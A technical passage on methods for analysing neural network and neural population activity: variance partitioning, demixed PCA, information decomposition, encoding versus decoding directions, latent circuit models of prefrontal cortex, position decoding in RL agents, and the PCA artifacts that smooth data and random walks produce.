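A variable's share also depends on which variance is used as the total. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided the variance in the hidden states of six language models among word, grammatical class and their interaction, using words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. When they averaged the hidden states for each word in each class, the word accounted for 66–85% of the variance between averages, and for 83–90% in a second analysis of nouns as subjects or objects. As a share of the variance between single occurrences, the word accounted for only 19–38%, class for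 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% was specific to the context in which the word appeared.

Averaging over a few occurrences leaves noise that would inflate all three parts, so Houghton and colleagues applied the same kind of split-half correction that works for the participation ratio.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits hidden states by position in the text and by the text itself. It reports a "relative norm" for position of 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same collection of texts. The relative norm is the largest spread of the position averages along any one direction, divided by the largest spread of the full states along any one direction, so it isn't the fraction of total variance that position explains.

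### Demixed PCA

Marginalisation shows how much variance belongs to each variable but doesn't provide axes for plotting. PCA provides axes, but each can combine signals from several task variables, as *The geometry of cognition* (2026) notes. Demixed PCA (dPCA), including the version by Kobak and colleagues, looks for axes that each capture one part of the marginalised variance.

**1. Split the data.** $X$ is the centred table of activity, with one row per neuron and one column per data point. In an experiment with stimuli and decisions, dPCA splits it into

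$$X = X_{\text{time}} + X_{\text{stimulus}} + X_{\text{decision}} + X_{\text{interaction}} + X_{\text{noise}}$$

The time part is the same in all conditions. Each of the next three parts includes its own changes over time, because Kobak and colleagues expect every signal to vary during a trial.

**2. Find two sets of axes for each part.** For part $\phi$, dPCA minimizes

$$L_\phi = \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

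The decoder $D_\phi$ computes a few scores from the full activity, and the encoder $F_\phi$ turns those scores back into a pattern across neurons. PCA uses the same axes for both steps, but dPCA lets them differ so that it can separate task variables whose effects on activity overlap. For example, suppose that in a network of two neurons the stimulus $s$ moves activity along (1, 0) and time $t$ moves it along (1, 1), so the activity is $(s + t,\ t)$. Projecting onto (1, 0) gives $s + t$, which mixes the two variables. The decoder (1, −1) gives exactly $s$, and the encoder (1, 0) then restores the stimulus pattern $(s, 0)$.

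The third step is to solve for the axes. Ordinary regression of $X_\phi$ on $X$ gives the matrix $A = X_\phi X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}$. PCA of the predictions $AX$ gives their leading directions $U$. The encoder is $U$ and the decoder is $U^\top A$.

Adding the ridge penalty $\mu \lVert F_\phi D_\phi \rVert^2$ to the loss changes the inverse in $A$ to $(XX^\top + \mu I)^{-1}$.

**5. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation.** Kobak and colleagues held out one trial per neuron in each condition and fitted the axes to averages of the remaining trials. They applied the axes to the held-out trials and measured how well the result reproduced each part of the training averages. They repeated this for ten random splits and chose the penalty with the smallest average error. In their data, the best penalty was hardly better than no penalty, probably because their noise estimate already stabilized the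 regression.

One dataset contains recordings from 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The six possible first frequencies and two possible decisions gave 12 conditions. Two simpler methods, which use regression to find one axis for the stimulus and one for the decision, captured only 22–23% of the variance in the averaged firing rates, though such axes are useful for decoding. The first six principal components captured 69%, but they mixed the task variables.

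To measure mixing, Kobak and colleagues calculated the largest fraction of each neuron's or component's variance that came from a single part. A value of 1 means no mixing. The average was 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components. In this dataset, the dPCA components also explained almost as much total variance as the principal components.

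After a correction for noise, the time part accounted for 65–90% of the variance across the four datasets. The stimulus and decision together can therefore explain only a minority of the variance in neurons that clearly encode both.

The method requires discrete variables, data for every combination of their values and, in the authors' experience, at least about 100 neurons. It also fails if two variables move the activity in the same directions. The circular-track network has enough units, and position can be divided into bins, but the network's position code poses a different problem.

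### A position code that changes with phase

As the circular-track network moves from LM1 to LM2, the reference for its position code shifts from the last landmark towards the whole track. In an idealized version of trials where the first landmark the animal meets is b, at 120°, the hidden states lie on the same circle in both phases. The angle around this circle is the animal's angle from b in LM1 and the animal's angle on the track in LM2, so the states for any given position are 120° apart between the two phases.

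With equal numbers of data points everywhere, averaging the two states at one position gives a point at half the circle's radius, so the main effect of position is 0.5² = 25% of the variance. Averaging over positions gives the centre of the circle in both phases, so phase explains nothing. The interaction accounts for the other 75%. More generally, if the code rotates by an angle $\delta$ between phases, the shares are

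$$\text{position} = \cos^2(\delta/2), \qquad \text{phase} = 0, \qquad \text{interaction} = \sin^2(\delta/2)$$

At 180°, neither variable has a main effect, although position determines the hidden state completely within each phase.

Reporting that position explains 25% of the variance would badly understate how much this network encodes position. A nested comparison gives 25% if the analyst removes only the position columns, and 100% if the analyst also removes the position-by-phase columns. It is more informative to report the share that position explains within each phase, which is 100% in both, together with the size of the interaction. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures the additive part instead of the interaction, using the R² of a sum of separate parts for each concept, which would be 0.25 here.

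Whether there is an interaction also depends on how the analyst defines the variables. A single variable defined as the angle from b in LM1 and the angle on the track in LM2 would explain everything without an interaction. Kobak and colleagues found a similar case in monkeys that saw two squares in succession, at either the same or opposite locations. dPCA found strong interactions between the first location and the monkey's decision about whether the locations matched. The first location and the decision together determine the second location, so the interaction components reflected the second stimulus.

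Interactions can also grow inside a network because the task requires them. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on sequences from three random processes. In each process, the next token's probabilities depend on the current token, so a good prediction requires the combination of process and token. At the end of a sequence, the interaction between process and token accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance between combinations in the first layer and 51% in the last. In a second experiment, the tokens were rolls of biased dice. Each roll had no effect on the next, and the interaction never accounted for more than 1.3% of the variance.

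An interaction can carry information about one of its variables. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs across all words, then trained classifiers to distinguish noun and verb uses of the same word. The classifiers were 90% and 94% accurate on the largest models of the two families, where chance is 50%. The hidden states therefore carry much more information about grammatical class than its main effect of 1–3% suggests.

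Very small interactions deserve less attention. In another experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. When a language contained no interaction, networks with rectified units still showed a statistically detectable one in 45% of runs, against an expected 5%. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks. Linear networks can't produce an interaction from such a language, so it comes from the activation function.

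### Pooling across units

A percentage for the whole hidden state combines many units, and there are two common ways to do this. One adds up the explained variance of all the units and divides by their total variance. The other calculates each unit's share and takes the mean. In this invented example, they rank position and speed differently:

| | Variance | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.50 | 70% | 10% |
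| Unit 2 | 0.05 | 10% | 60% |
| Unit 3 | 0.05 | 10% | 60% |
| Share of summed variance | | 60% | 18% |
| Mean of the units' shares | | 30% | 43% |

The share of summed variance describes squared distances in state space. It stays the same if the analyst replaces the units with all their principal components, so it is well suited to use with PCA. As in PCA, a single unit with a large range can dominate the result. The mean of the units' individual shares gives all units equal weight. Scaling every unit to a variance of 1 makes the two measures equal.

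Transformers often have a few units with extremely high variance, so Houghton and colleagues divided each unit's activity by its standard deviation before splitting the variance. Kobak and colleagues instead excluded the few neurons that fired more than 50 times per second on average. The summed variance is a reasonable default for the tanh units of the circular-track network, but reporting the scaled figure as well takes one extra line. A variable that explains a large share of the variance does not necessarily play a large role in the network's behaviour.

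### Unique, redundant and joint information

Shared variance can be negative because it is the difference between two quantities: what either predictor could supply, and what only the two together can. Information theory offers a way to separate them. The mutual information $I(Y{:}X)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Partial information decomposition splits the information from two sources into four parts that are never negative:

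$$I(Y{:}X_1,X_2) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information about $Y$ unique to $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively, $R$ is the redundant information available from either source, and $S$ is the joint information, or synergy, available only from both together. $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone provide $I(Y{:}X_1) = U_1 + R$ and $I(Y{:}X_2) = U_2 + R$ respectively. The standard example of synergy is exclusive or (XOR), where $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is 1. Either bit alone provides no information about $Y$, but both together provide one bit of information.

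These are three equations for four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) uses one based on decisions. $X_1$ has no unique information about $Y$ if a person who sees only $X_2$ can do at least as well as a person who sees only $X_1$, whatever the choices and rewards. The unique information in $X_1$ is the smallest amount of information about $Y$ that $X_1$ can add to $X_2$, across all joint distributions that preserve each source's relationship with $Y$. Other definitions give different answers.

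If all the variables are Gaussian, there is an exact formula, and only the source with the stronger correlation with $Y$ can have unique information. For the two worked cases, it gives:

| Bits | Position plus landmarks | Position minus landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Unique to either | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The joint information is the same in both cases, and only the redundancy differs. Both signals are equally strongly related to the response, so seeing one is as useful as seeing the other, and neither has any unique information. The nested models still gave each signal a "unique variance" of 8% or 26%, because removing a predictor from a regression loses both its unique information and the joint information.

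The information measures have another advantage for artificial units. Passing a response through tanh changes its R² values but not the information terms, because tanh is invertible.

Pakman and colleagues applied the decomposition to small recurrent networks with five hidden tanh units. Each input was a point from one of 4, 6, 8 or 10 clusters arranged around a circle, with neighbouring clusters in opposite classes, which generalizes XOR. The network received the point for one time step and had to output its class ten steps later. For every pair of hidden units, they used 1,000 test points to estimate how much information the pair's activations provided about the output one step later. This analysis treats the units as predictors rather than as responses, as an encoding model would.

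On average, unique, redundant and joint information all rose with the number of clusters. But networks trained on the same task differed greatly in their ratio of joint to unique information. In networks with more unique information, some units could classify a large part of the input space alone. One unit in a 10-cluster network had an average of 1.74 for unique information and 0.13 for joint information, while another unit in the same network had 0 for unique and 0.37 for joint. Networks with more joint information had no such units and relied on combinations of units instead.

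This is good evidence that equally trained networks can distribute the same computation differently, since maps of each unit's response to the inputs showed the same contrast. It is less clear how well the method would work on 128 units, because Pakman and colleagues' estimates cover only two sources at a time and imperfect optimization biases the unique information upwards. For most encoding analyses, nested models with explicit interaction terms are easier to fit and check. The information decomposition is most useful when a negative shared variance suggests that two predictors together carry information that neither carries alone.

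## Directions for task variables: encoding and decoding

A unit can help a decoder predict a task variable even if the unit itself is unrelated to that variable. Suppose unit 1 carries a signal $s$, such as running speed, plus noise $d$, and unit 2 carries the same noise and nothing else:

$$h_1 = s + d, \qquad h_2 = d$$

A linear decoder with weights of 1 on unit 1 and −1 on unit 2 recovers $s$ exactly, as in the demixed PCA example with stimulus and time. If the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, a linear decoder can predict 20% of the signal's variance from unit 1 alone, none from unit 2 alone, and all of it from both units together.

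The signal therefore has two directions in state space. When $s$ changes, only unit 1 changes, so the state moves along (1, 0), the encoding direction. The decoder weights (1, −1) give the decoding direction, which is 45° away. An analyst needs the encoding direction to find which units respond to speed, and the decoding direction to estimate speed from the hidden state.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain-imaging researchers against treating decoder weights as a map of where a signal is. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel's average, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the second channel cancels part of the noise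 in the first. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

It is also a mistake to conclude from a zero decoder weight that a unit does not respond to speed. If a third unit is a copy of unit 1 with added noise, it responds to speed just as strongly as unit 1, but its decoder weight is zero because units 1 and 2 already determine speed exactly.

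### From decoder weights to an encoding pattern

Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts one direction into the other. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the units, let the columns of $W$ be the decoder weights for one or more variables, and let $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ be the covariance matrix of the decoder's outputs $\hat s = W^\top h$. The encoding patterns are the columns of

$$A = C\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

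For a single variable, this is $a = Cw/\operatorname{var}(\hat s)$. In the two-unit example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The decoder's output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and unit 2 correctly drops out.

The product $Cw$ contains each unit's covariance with the decoder's output, so the formula amounts to regressing each unit on that output. If the decoder is fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is also proportional to each unit's covariance with the task variable, so an analyst who wants only the pattern can compute that covariance and skip the decoder.

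The formula is especially simple for principal component scores because they are uncorrelated. Each component's entry in the pattern is its decoder weight times its eigenvalue, divided by the variance of the decoder's output. A component with a hundredth of the first component's variance needs a decoder weight 100 times as large to have an equal entry in the pattern. Decoders often rely on such low-variance components, so a variable can be easy to decode even though it barely changes the state.

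Penalties don't make decoder weights interpretable. Haufe and colleagues simulated a grid of 64 channels containing a weak signal, a strong distractor and noise, then compared classifier weights with the signal's true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The weights were consistently large in one corner of the grid, where only the distractor was present. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlation to at least 0.96 for all three classifiers.

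The conversion doesn't separate variables that change together. If speed and the number of landmarks seen are correlated, a pattern computed for speed alone will include units that respond only to landmarks. An inaccurate decoder also produces an inaccurate pattern, because any noise left in its output is correlated with the units that carry this noise.

### Axes built from regression coefficients

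Another way to find directions is to start with an encoding model. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, using recordings from two monkeys that watched coloured moving dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the dots' main direction of motion or their main colour, so the same dots could require different answers. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The recordings came from 1,402 single neurons and small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements.

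Their method, targeted dimensionality reduction, has four steps:

1. Regress each unit's activity on choice, motion, colour and context.
2. Collect the coefficients for each variable into a vector with one entry per unit. The motion vector, for example, is the direction in which the population's state moves when motion evidence changes and the other variables stay the same.
3. Remove noise by keeping only the part of each vector that lies in the span of the first 12 principal components.
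4. Make the vectors perpendicular by subtracting from each one whatever it shares with those before it.

The resulting axes were reliable. When Mante and colleagues estimated the axes and average paths from two separate sets of trials, the paths from one set explained 94% of the variance in the other.

The last step depends on the order of the variables. Suppose the choice vector is (1, 0) and the motion vector is (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1.

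| Order | Choice axis | Motion axis | Effect of motion on (choice, motion) axes | Effect of choice on (choice, motion) axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Motion first | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Orthogonalizing the vectors keeps the first variable's direction and removes the part of the second vector that lies along it. If choice comes first, choice does not affect the score on the motion axis, but motion still affects the score on the choice axis. The perpendicular axes therefore separate the variables completely only if the original vectors were already perpendicular.

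Mante and colleagues put choice first when orthogonalizing the task vectors. This is a cautious order for testing whether sensory evidence has its own signal, because movement along the choice axis cannot produce a signal on the motion axis. The drawback is visible in their second monkey, F, whose colour and choice vectors were strongly correlated. Little of the colour vector remained after the subtraction, and the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance.

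### Regression axes in networks with known connections

In an artificial network, an analyst can compare regression axes with the connections that produce the activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of tanh units in which this relationship is particularly clear. They designed the connections instead of training them. In the simplest case, the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is a random number plus $m_i n_j/N$, where $m$ and $n$ are two fixed vectors and $N$ is the number of units. For an external input with pattern $I$ and strength $u$, the average total input to unit $i$ settles at

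$$\mu_i = \kappa m_i + u I_i, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j \phi_j$$

where $\phi_j$ is the average activation of unit $j$. The network has its own decoding and encoding directions: $n$ contains the weights with which the recurrent connections read the state, and $m$ is the direction in which they then push it. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic confirmed that the first two principal components of the simulated activity lie in the plane of $m$ and $I$.

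From this equation, we can work out what a regression on $u$ would find. For inputs small enough that tanh is nearly a straight line, the coefficient vector is

$$I + \frac{n^\top I/N}{1 - n^\top m/N}\, m$$

If $I$ is perpendicular to $n$, the recurrent connections don't respond to the input, and the regression recovers $I$ alone. If the overlaps $n^\top I/N$ and $n^\top m/N$ are both 0.5, it recovers $I + m$, a mixture of the incoming signal and the network's response to it. A regression vector may therefore differ from the direction in which evidence enters the network.

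Mante and colleagues found the same kind of mixture in a recurrent network they trained on a version of the monkeys' task. When motion was irrelevant, the regression vector for motion closely matched the network's motion input weights. When motion was relevant, the vector also had a large component along the choice axis, because the network was accumulating the evidence along that axis. Subtracting the choice direction removes this component, which is another reason to put choice first.

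Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic showed that two pairs of connectivity vectors are enough for a network to perform this kind of context-dependent task.

### Does irrelevant evidence reach the prefrontal cortex?

One standard explanation of selective attention is that the brain weakens irrelevant signals at an early stage, before they reach the areas that make decisions. Mante and colleagues argued against this explanation as follows:

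1. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant evidence and only weakly on the irrelevant evidence.
2. If early filtering were responsible, irrelevant evidence should hardly move the prefrontal state along its own axis.
3. But irrelevant evidence did move the state. In monkey A, strong irrelevant motion moved it further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength, although only the relevant motion had a large effect on choices.
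4. The size of the signal on the motion axis therefore can't determine whether the evidence affects the choice.
5. The axes pointed in similar directions in both contexts, so the brain does not seem to select evidence by turning the motion axis towards or away from the choice axis.
6. The selection must therefore happen within the prefrontal cortex, through the way its activity develops after the evidence arrives.

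The trained network provided a possible mechanism. In each context, its activity can rest along a line of states when there is no sensory input, and position along this line represents accumulated evidence. A brief pulse of evidence pushes the state off the line, and the state then relaxes back to a point on it that depends on the inner product of the pulse with a "selection vector", which changes with context.

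For example, suppose the line points along (1, 0) and a motion pulse moves the state by (0.5, 1). If the selection vector is (1, 0.5), its inner product with the pulse is 1, and the state returns to the line 1 unit further along. If the selection vector is (1, −0.5), the inner product is zero and the state returns to where it started. The pulse initially moves the state 0.5 units along the line in both contexts, but the relaxation doubles this movement in one and cancels it in the other. Selection here depends on a decoding direction, the selection vector, which a plot of the encoding axes doesn't show.

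The third premise is weaker than it sounds. Mante and colleagues report that irrelevant signals were somewhat smaller than relevant ones, though they considered the difference too small to explain the behaviour. The colour signal in monkey F was also too ambiguous to confirm or rule out early filtering. The trained network is good evidence that late selection can work, but not that the cortex uses it, because the network's sensory inputs were designed to have the same strength in both contexts, which excluded early filtering.

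Two later analyses of prefrontal activity complicate the argument. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear dynamical models and found two explanations that performed equally well. Either the recurrent dynamics changed with context, or context subtly changed the inputs. Under the second explanation, a small change in input strength may matter more than it appears to in a projection. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) used a newer method for finding task-related dimensions and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information. But the code had several dimensions and changed over time, so one fixed axis per variable may miss part of the signal.

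The argument also assumes that motion evidence affects the choice through the same axis on which it appears. Regression can't test this.

### The latent circuit reply

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reached a different conclusion by fitting a small model circuit to the activity. With $h$ for the activity of all the units, $x$ for that of the model's few nodes, $u$ for the task inputs and $z$ for the outputs, their model is

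$$h = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions in state space, one per node. The eight nodes represent two contexts, two directions of motion, two colours and two choices.

A regression treats a unit's activity as a weighted sum of task variables that don't act on one another. The latent circuit lets the variables excite or inhibit each other through $w_{\text{rec}}$, and it must both reproduce the activity and perform the task. This approach also assumes that a few nodes with this particular update rule can generate the task-related activity of the whole population.

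Langdon and Engel first tested the method on recurrent networks of 50 units they had trained on the same task. In the network they describe in detail, the model explained 96% of the variance in test data. Its context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes, so the motion-context node suppressed colour and the colour-context node suppressed motion. They fitted 200 trained networks in total. The solutions formed three clusters, all of which showed this suppression.

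The model uses only the network's activity and behaviour, so its predictions about the connections can be checked. The network's true connections, expressed in terms of the eight directions, had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's connections. To weaken the model's connection from node $j$ to node $i$ in the network itself, Langdon and Engel then subtracted a multiple of $q_i q_j^\top$ from the network's weight matrix, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$.

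- Weakening the inhibition of colour by the motion context made the network's choices depend on colour when they should have depended only on motion.
- Weakening the connection from "red" to "right" reduced the number of rightward choices in the colour context.

The small circuit predicted both effects.

They also compared two directions for motion in the same network. One was the decoding direction from a linear regression that predicted motion strength from the activity, with an R² of 0.53 on test data. The other was the motion axis of the latent circuit. Irrelevant motion was clearly visible along the decoding direction but suppressed along the latent-circuit axis. Pushing the state along the latent-circuit axis shifted the network's choices, while an equally large push along the decoding direction had little effect.

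Projections onto two different axes can show different amounts of suppression and both be accurate. Suppose a fixed amount of motion evidence moves the state by (1, 1) when it is relevant and by (1, 0) when it is not. The irrelevant signal is then not suppressed at all along the first axis and is completely suppressed along the second. A regression pooled over both contexts gives the average direction, (1, 0.5), along which the irrelevant signal is two thirds as large as the relevant one. If only the second axis affects the choice, the signal along the first is present but does not influence behaviour.

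The changes to the connections strongly support the claim that these artificial networks suppress irrelevant evidence. The comparison of pushes is less decisive as a reply to Mante and colleagues, because they found their axes with encoding regressions, while Langdon and Engel pushed along decoder weights. The two-unit example shows how far apart these directions can be. A push along the encoding axis would be a more direct test.

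The two proposed mechanisms are also more compatible than they appear. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their own networks and concluded that these vectors describe what the inhibitory circuit does near a resting state.

### Suppression in the monkey data

Langdon and Engel fitted the latent circuit to Mante and colleagues' recordings and found that irrelevant motion and colour were suppressed in both monkeys. When they refitted the model with all connections between the nodes set to zero, irrelevant evidence was less suppressed, in line with the original regression results. The choice of model therefore accounts for much of the disagreement.

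Several findings support the version with connections. It captured 11.0% and 7.0% of the total variance in the two monkeys, compared with 0.6% and 1.1% for the version without them. It also correctly predicted that suppression would be weaker on trials when the monkey chose wrongly, as expected if suppression keeps irrelevant evidence from affecting choices. This comparison used trials on which motion and colour indicated opposite answers, where failure to ignore the irrelevant evidence is a likely cause of errors.

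A circuit that has to perform the task might show suppression regardless of the neural responses it is fitted to. To check this, Langdon and Engel shuffled the neural responses across trial conditions but kept each trial's inputs and correct outputs together. Circuits fitted to the shuffled data still had to solve the task, but their connections varied more than those of circuits fitted to the real data. The recordings therefore constrain the fitted circuit. However, the test compares all the connections at once, so it does not show how much of the suppression comes from the recordings.

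The evidence for suppression is much weaker in the monkeys than in the artificial networks. The fitted directions leave around 90% of the variance unexplained, and nobody has stimulated neurons along these directions to see whether the monkeys' choices change.

### Decoding position from a foraging agent

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used decoders to study memory and planning in artificial agents. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid world like the one in Berg's thesis, with a new layout in each episode. The agent sees only the cells around it and has a recurrent layer of 512 units. It learns from rewards for staying healthy, fed, hydrated and rested. In most experiments, it was also trained to output its position relative to its starting point. The squared error of this output is called the auxiliary position loss.

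The decoder was a ridge regression that predicted the agent's horizontal and vertical position at an earlier or later time from the 512 current activations. The researchers fitted it separately for each time offset. As in Berg's stricter test, they trained it on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the last 25%. They added the ridge penalty because some units stay inactive for entire episodes, which would otherwise leave their weights undetermined. For positions up to 50–100 steps in the past or future, the decoder was more accurate than a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement.

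Without the auxiliary position loss, decoding fell to chance, so the survival task alone did not produce the linear position code. The auxiliary loss trains the agent to report its position from its hidden state, which makes it almost certain that the current position will be decodable. Successful decoding with this loss is therefore little evidence of what agents learn without it.

The results for future positions are more interesting but don't necessarily indicate planning. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call them "a strong indicator of planning", but an agent that tends to keep walking in the same direction has a predictable future position even if it doesn't plan. The average-displacement baseline ignores the agent's heading. A stronger baseline would predict the future position from the agent's current position, heading and recent path. One could then test whether adding the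 hidden state improves the prediction.

The chance-level result also does not show that the information is absent, because a linear decoder can miss information that the network stores in a curved or context-dependent form, or in a form that changes between the first and last parts of an episode. The agents without the auxiliary loss moved much like the others, although they performed worse in large arenas, so they may have kept track of places in some other way.

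Simmons-Edler and colleagues also compared the decoder weights of individual units. The units with large weights for past positions overlapped with those with large weights for future positions, but less so at longer time offsets. They interpreted this as evidence of partly separate groups of units. Decoder weights are weak evidence for this, because a unit can have a large weight only because it cancels noise in another unit. Converting the weights to encoding patterns first would show which units vary with past and future positions.

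### Controls for a decoder

Decoding from an untrained network shows how much of a decoder's accuracy comes from the inputs and the architecture. A recurrent network retains traces of recent inputs even when its weights are random. Suppose one unit in an untrained network adds up the velocity input but loses 10% of its total at each step. If velocities at different steps are independent, this unit alone predicts the distance travelled over the last 10 steps with an R² of 0.81, but over the last 100 steps with an R² of only 0.19. Decoding recent movement from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training created a position code. It is much better evidence if the decoder is accurate over a whole trial and well above its accuracy on an untrained network.

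The untrained network should receive the same inputs as the trained one. If an untrained agent chooses its own actions, it will visit different places, and the decoding problem will differ. Replaying the trained agent's observations through the untrained network avoids this. The ForageWorld agents trained without the auxiliary position loss are a similar control. They had the same recurrent architecture and kinds of observations, but position decoding was at chance, which suggests that the architecture and observations alone do not produce a linear position code.

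Shuffling the labels tests the decoding procedure itself. The analyst randomly reassigns the task variable's values among the hidden states, refits the decoder and measures its accuracy. With 512 units and 2,000 independent rows, an unpenalized regression will explain about 26% of the variance in pure noise on the rows used to fit it, but it should explain none on properly separated test data. If a decoder still does well on test data with shuffled labels, the training and test data may overlap, or one label may be so common that guessing it is usually right.

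As in session permutation, the analyst should swap whole trials, not single time steps. The analyst should also choose the penalty and any other settings again for each shuffle, because that choice is part of the procedure.

The two controls rule out different explanations. Decoding better than with shuffled labels doesn't show that training created the code, because an untrained network that carries real information about its inputs will also pass this test. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one can miss flaws in the procedure that raise the accuracy of both. For a claim about memory, it is also useful to compare against a decoder that receives only the current inputs. On the circular track, this decoder would do poorly for most of the trial, when the landmark inputs are silent.

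## Shapes that smooth data produce under PCA

Plots of principal components need controls, just as decoders do. A hidden state usually changes little from one time step to the next, and this smoothness alone can produce arcs, horseshoes and loops in a plot of two components. It can also produce regular waves in a plot of component scores over time, even if nothing in the network oscillates.

### Why the components are waves

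PCA of a single run can be computed from the inner products between time steps instead of the covariances between units. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the centred hidden states at the $n$ time steps, and let $G$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of their inner products. Each non-zero eigenvalue of $G$ is $n$ times the variance of one principal component, and its eigenvector gives that component's score at each time step, up to scale.

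Suppose the inner product of two states depends only on the number of steps $j$ between them, and call it $g(j)$. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave replaces each value of the wave with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Away from the ends of the run,

$$\sum_j g(j)\cos(\omega(t+j)) = \Big[\sum_j g(j)\cos(\omega j)\Big]\cos(\omega t)$$

because the sine terms for $j$ and $-j$ cancel. The result is the original wave at a different height, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue.

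For example, if $g$ is 1 for a state with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring states and 0 for all others, a wave with a period of 12 steps has an eigenvalue of 1 + cos 30° = 1.87, while one with a period of 3 steps has an eigenvalue of 1 + cos 120° = 0.5. The slower wave has the larger eigenvalue because its neighbouring values reinforce each other, whereas those of the faster wave partly cancel. PCA orders components by eigenvalue, so the slowest waves come first in smooth data.

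The argument also applies to states ordered along a track, a calendar or a map. The components are exact sinusoids if the order wraps around, as in the tuned ring. If the order has two ends, they are only approximately sinusoids, and the first is usually about half a cycle, running from one extreme to the other. Plotting one sinusoid against another gives a Lissajous curve.

### A random walk in many dimensions

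A random walk is a useful test case because it has no periodicity, target or preferred direction. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two states is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps between them.

Let time run from 0 to 1. After centring, the inner product of the states at times $s$ and $t$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}|t-s|$ plus terms that depend on $s$ alone or $t$ alone. These extra terms add only a constant to the eigenvector equation, because scores average to zero. A component's scores $u(t)$ must then satisfy

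$$-\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |t-s|\,u(s)\,ds + \text{constant} = \lambda u(t)$$

Differentiating twice gives $-u = \lambda u''$, and the first derivative shows that $u$ is flat at both ends. The solutions are

$$u_k(t) = \cos(\pi k t), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2k^2}, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

| Component | Scores over the run | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
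| 1 | Half a cycle | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | One cycle | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | One and a half cycles | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | Two cycles | 3.8% | 86.5% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived these shares by a different route and confirmed them on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. (Their formula for the total variance leaves out the centring and is three times too large, but they then scale the shares to add up to 1, which gives the right result.)

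The participation ratio of such a walk is exactly 2.5, so a path that takes every step in a new direction can look almost flat by two common measures.

Plotting the second component against the first gives an arc, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ is a parabola in $\cos\theta$. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself once, forming a loop. The two states at the crossing come one sixth and five sixths of the way through the walk, and in state space they are 1.4 times as far apart as a typical pair.

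The same shapes appear in several variants of the random walk. If the walk has a steady drift, the first component follows the drift and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift. Momentum, which makes each step resemble the last, doesn't change each component's share of the variance in long walks.

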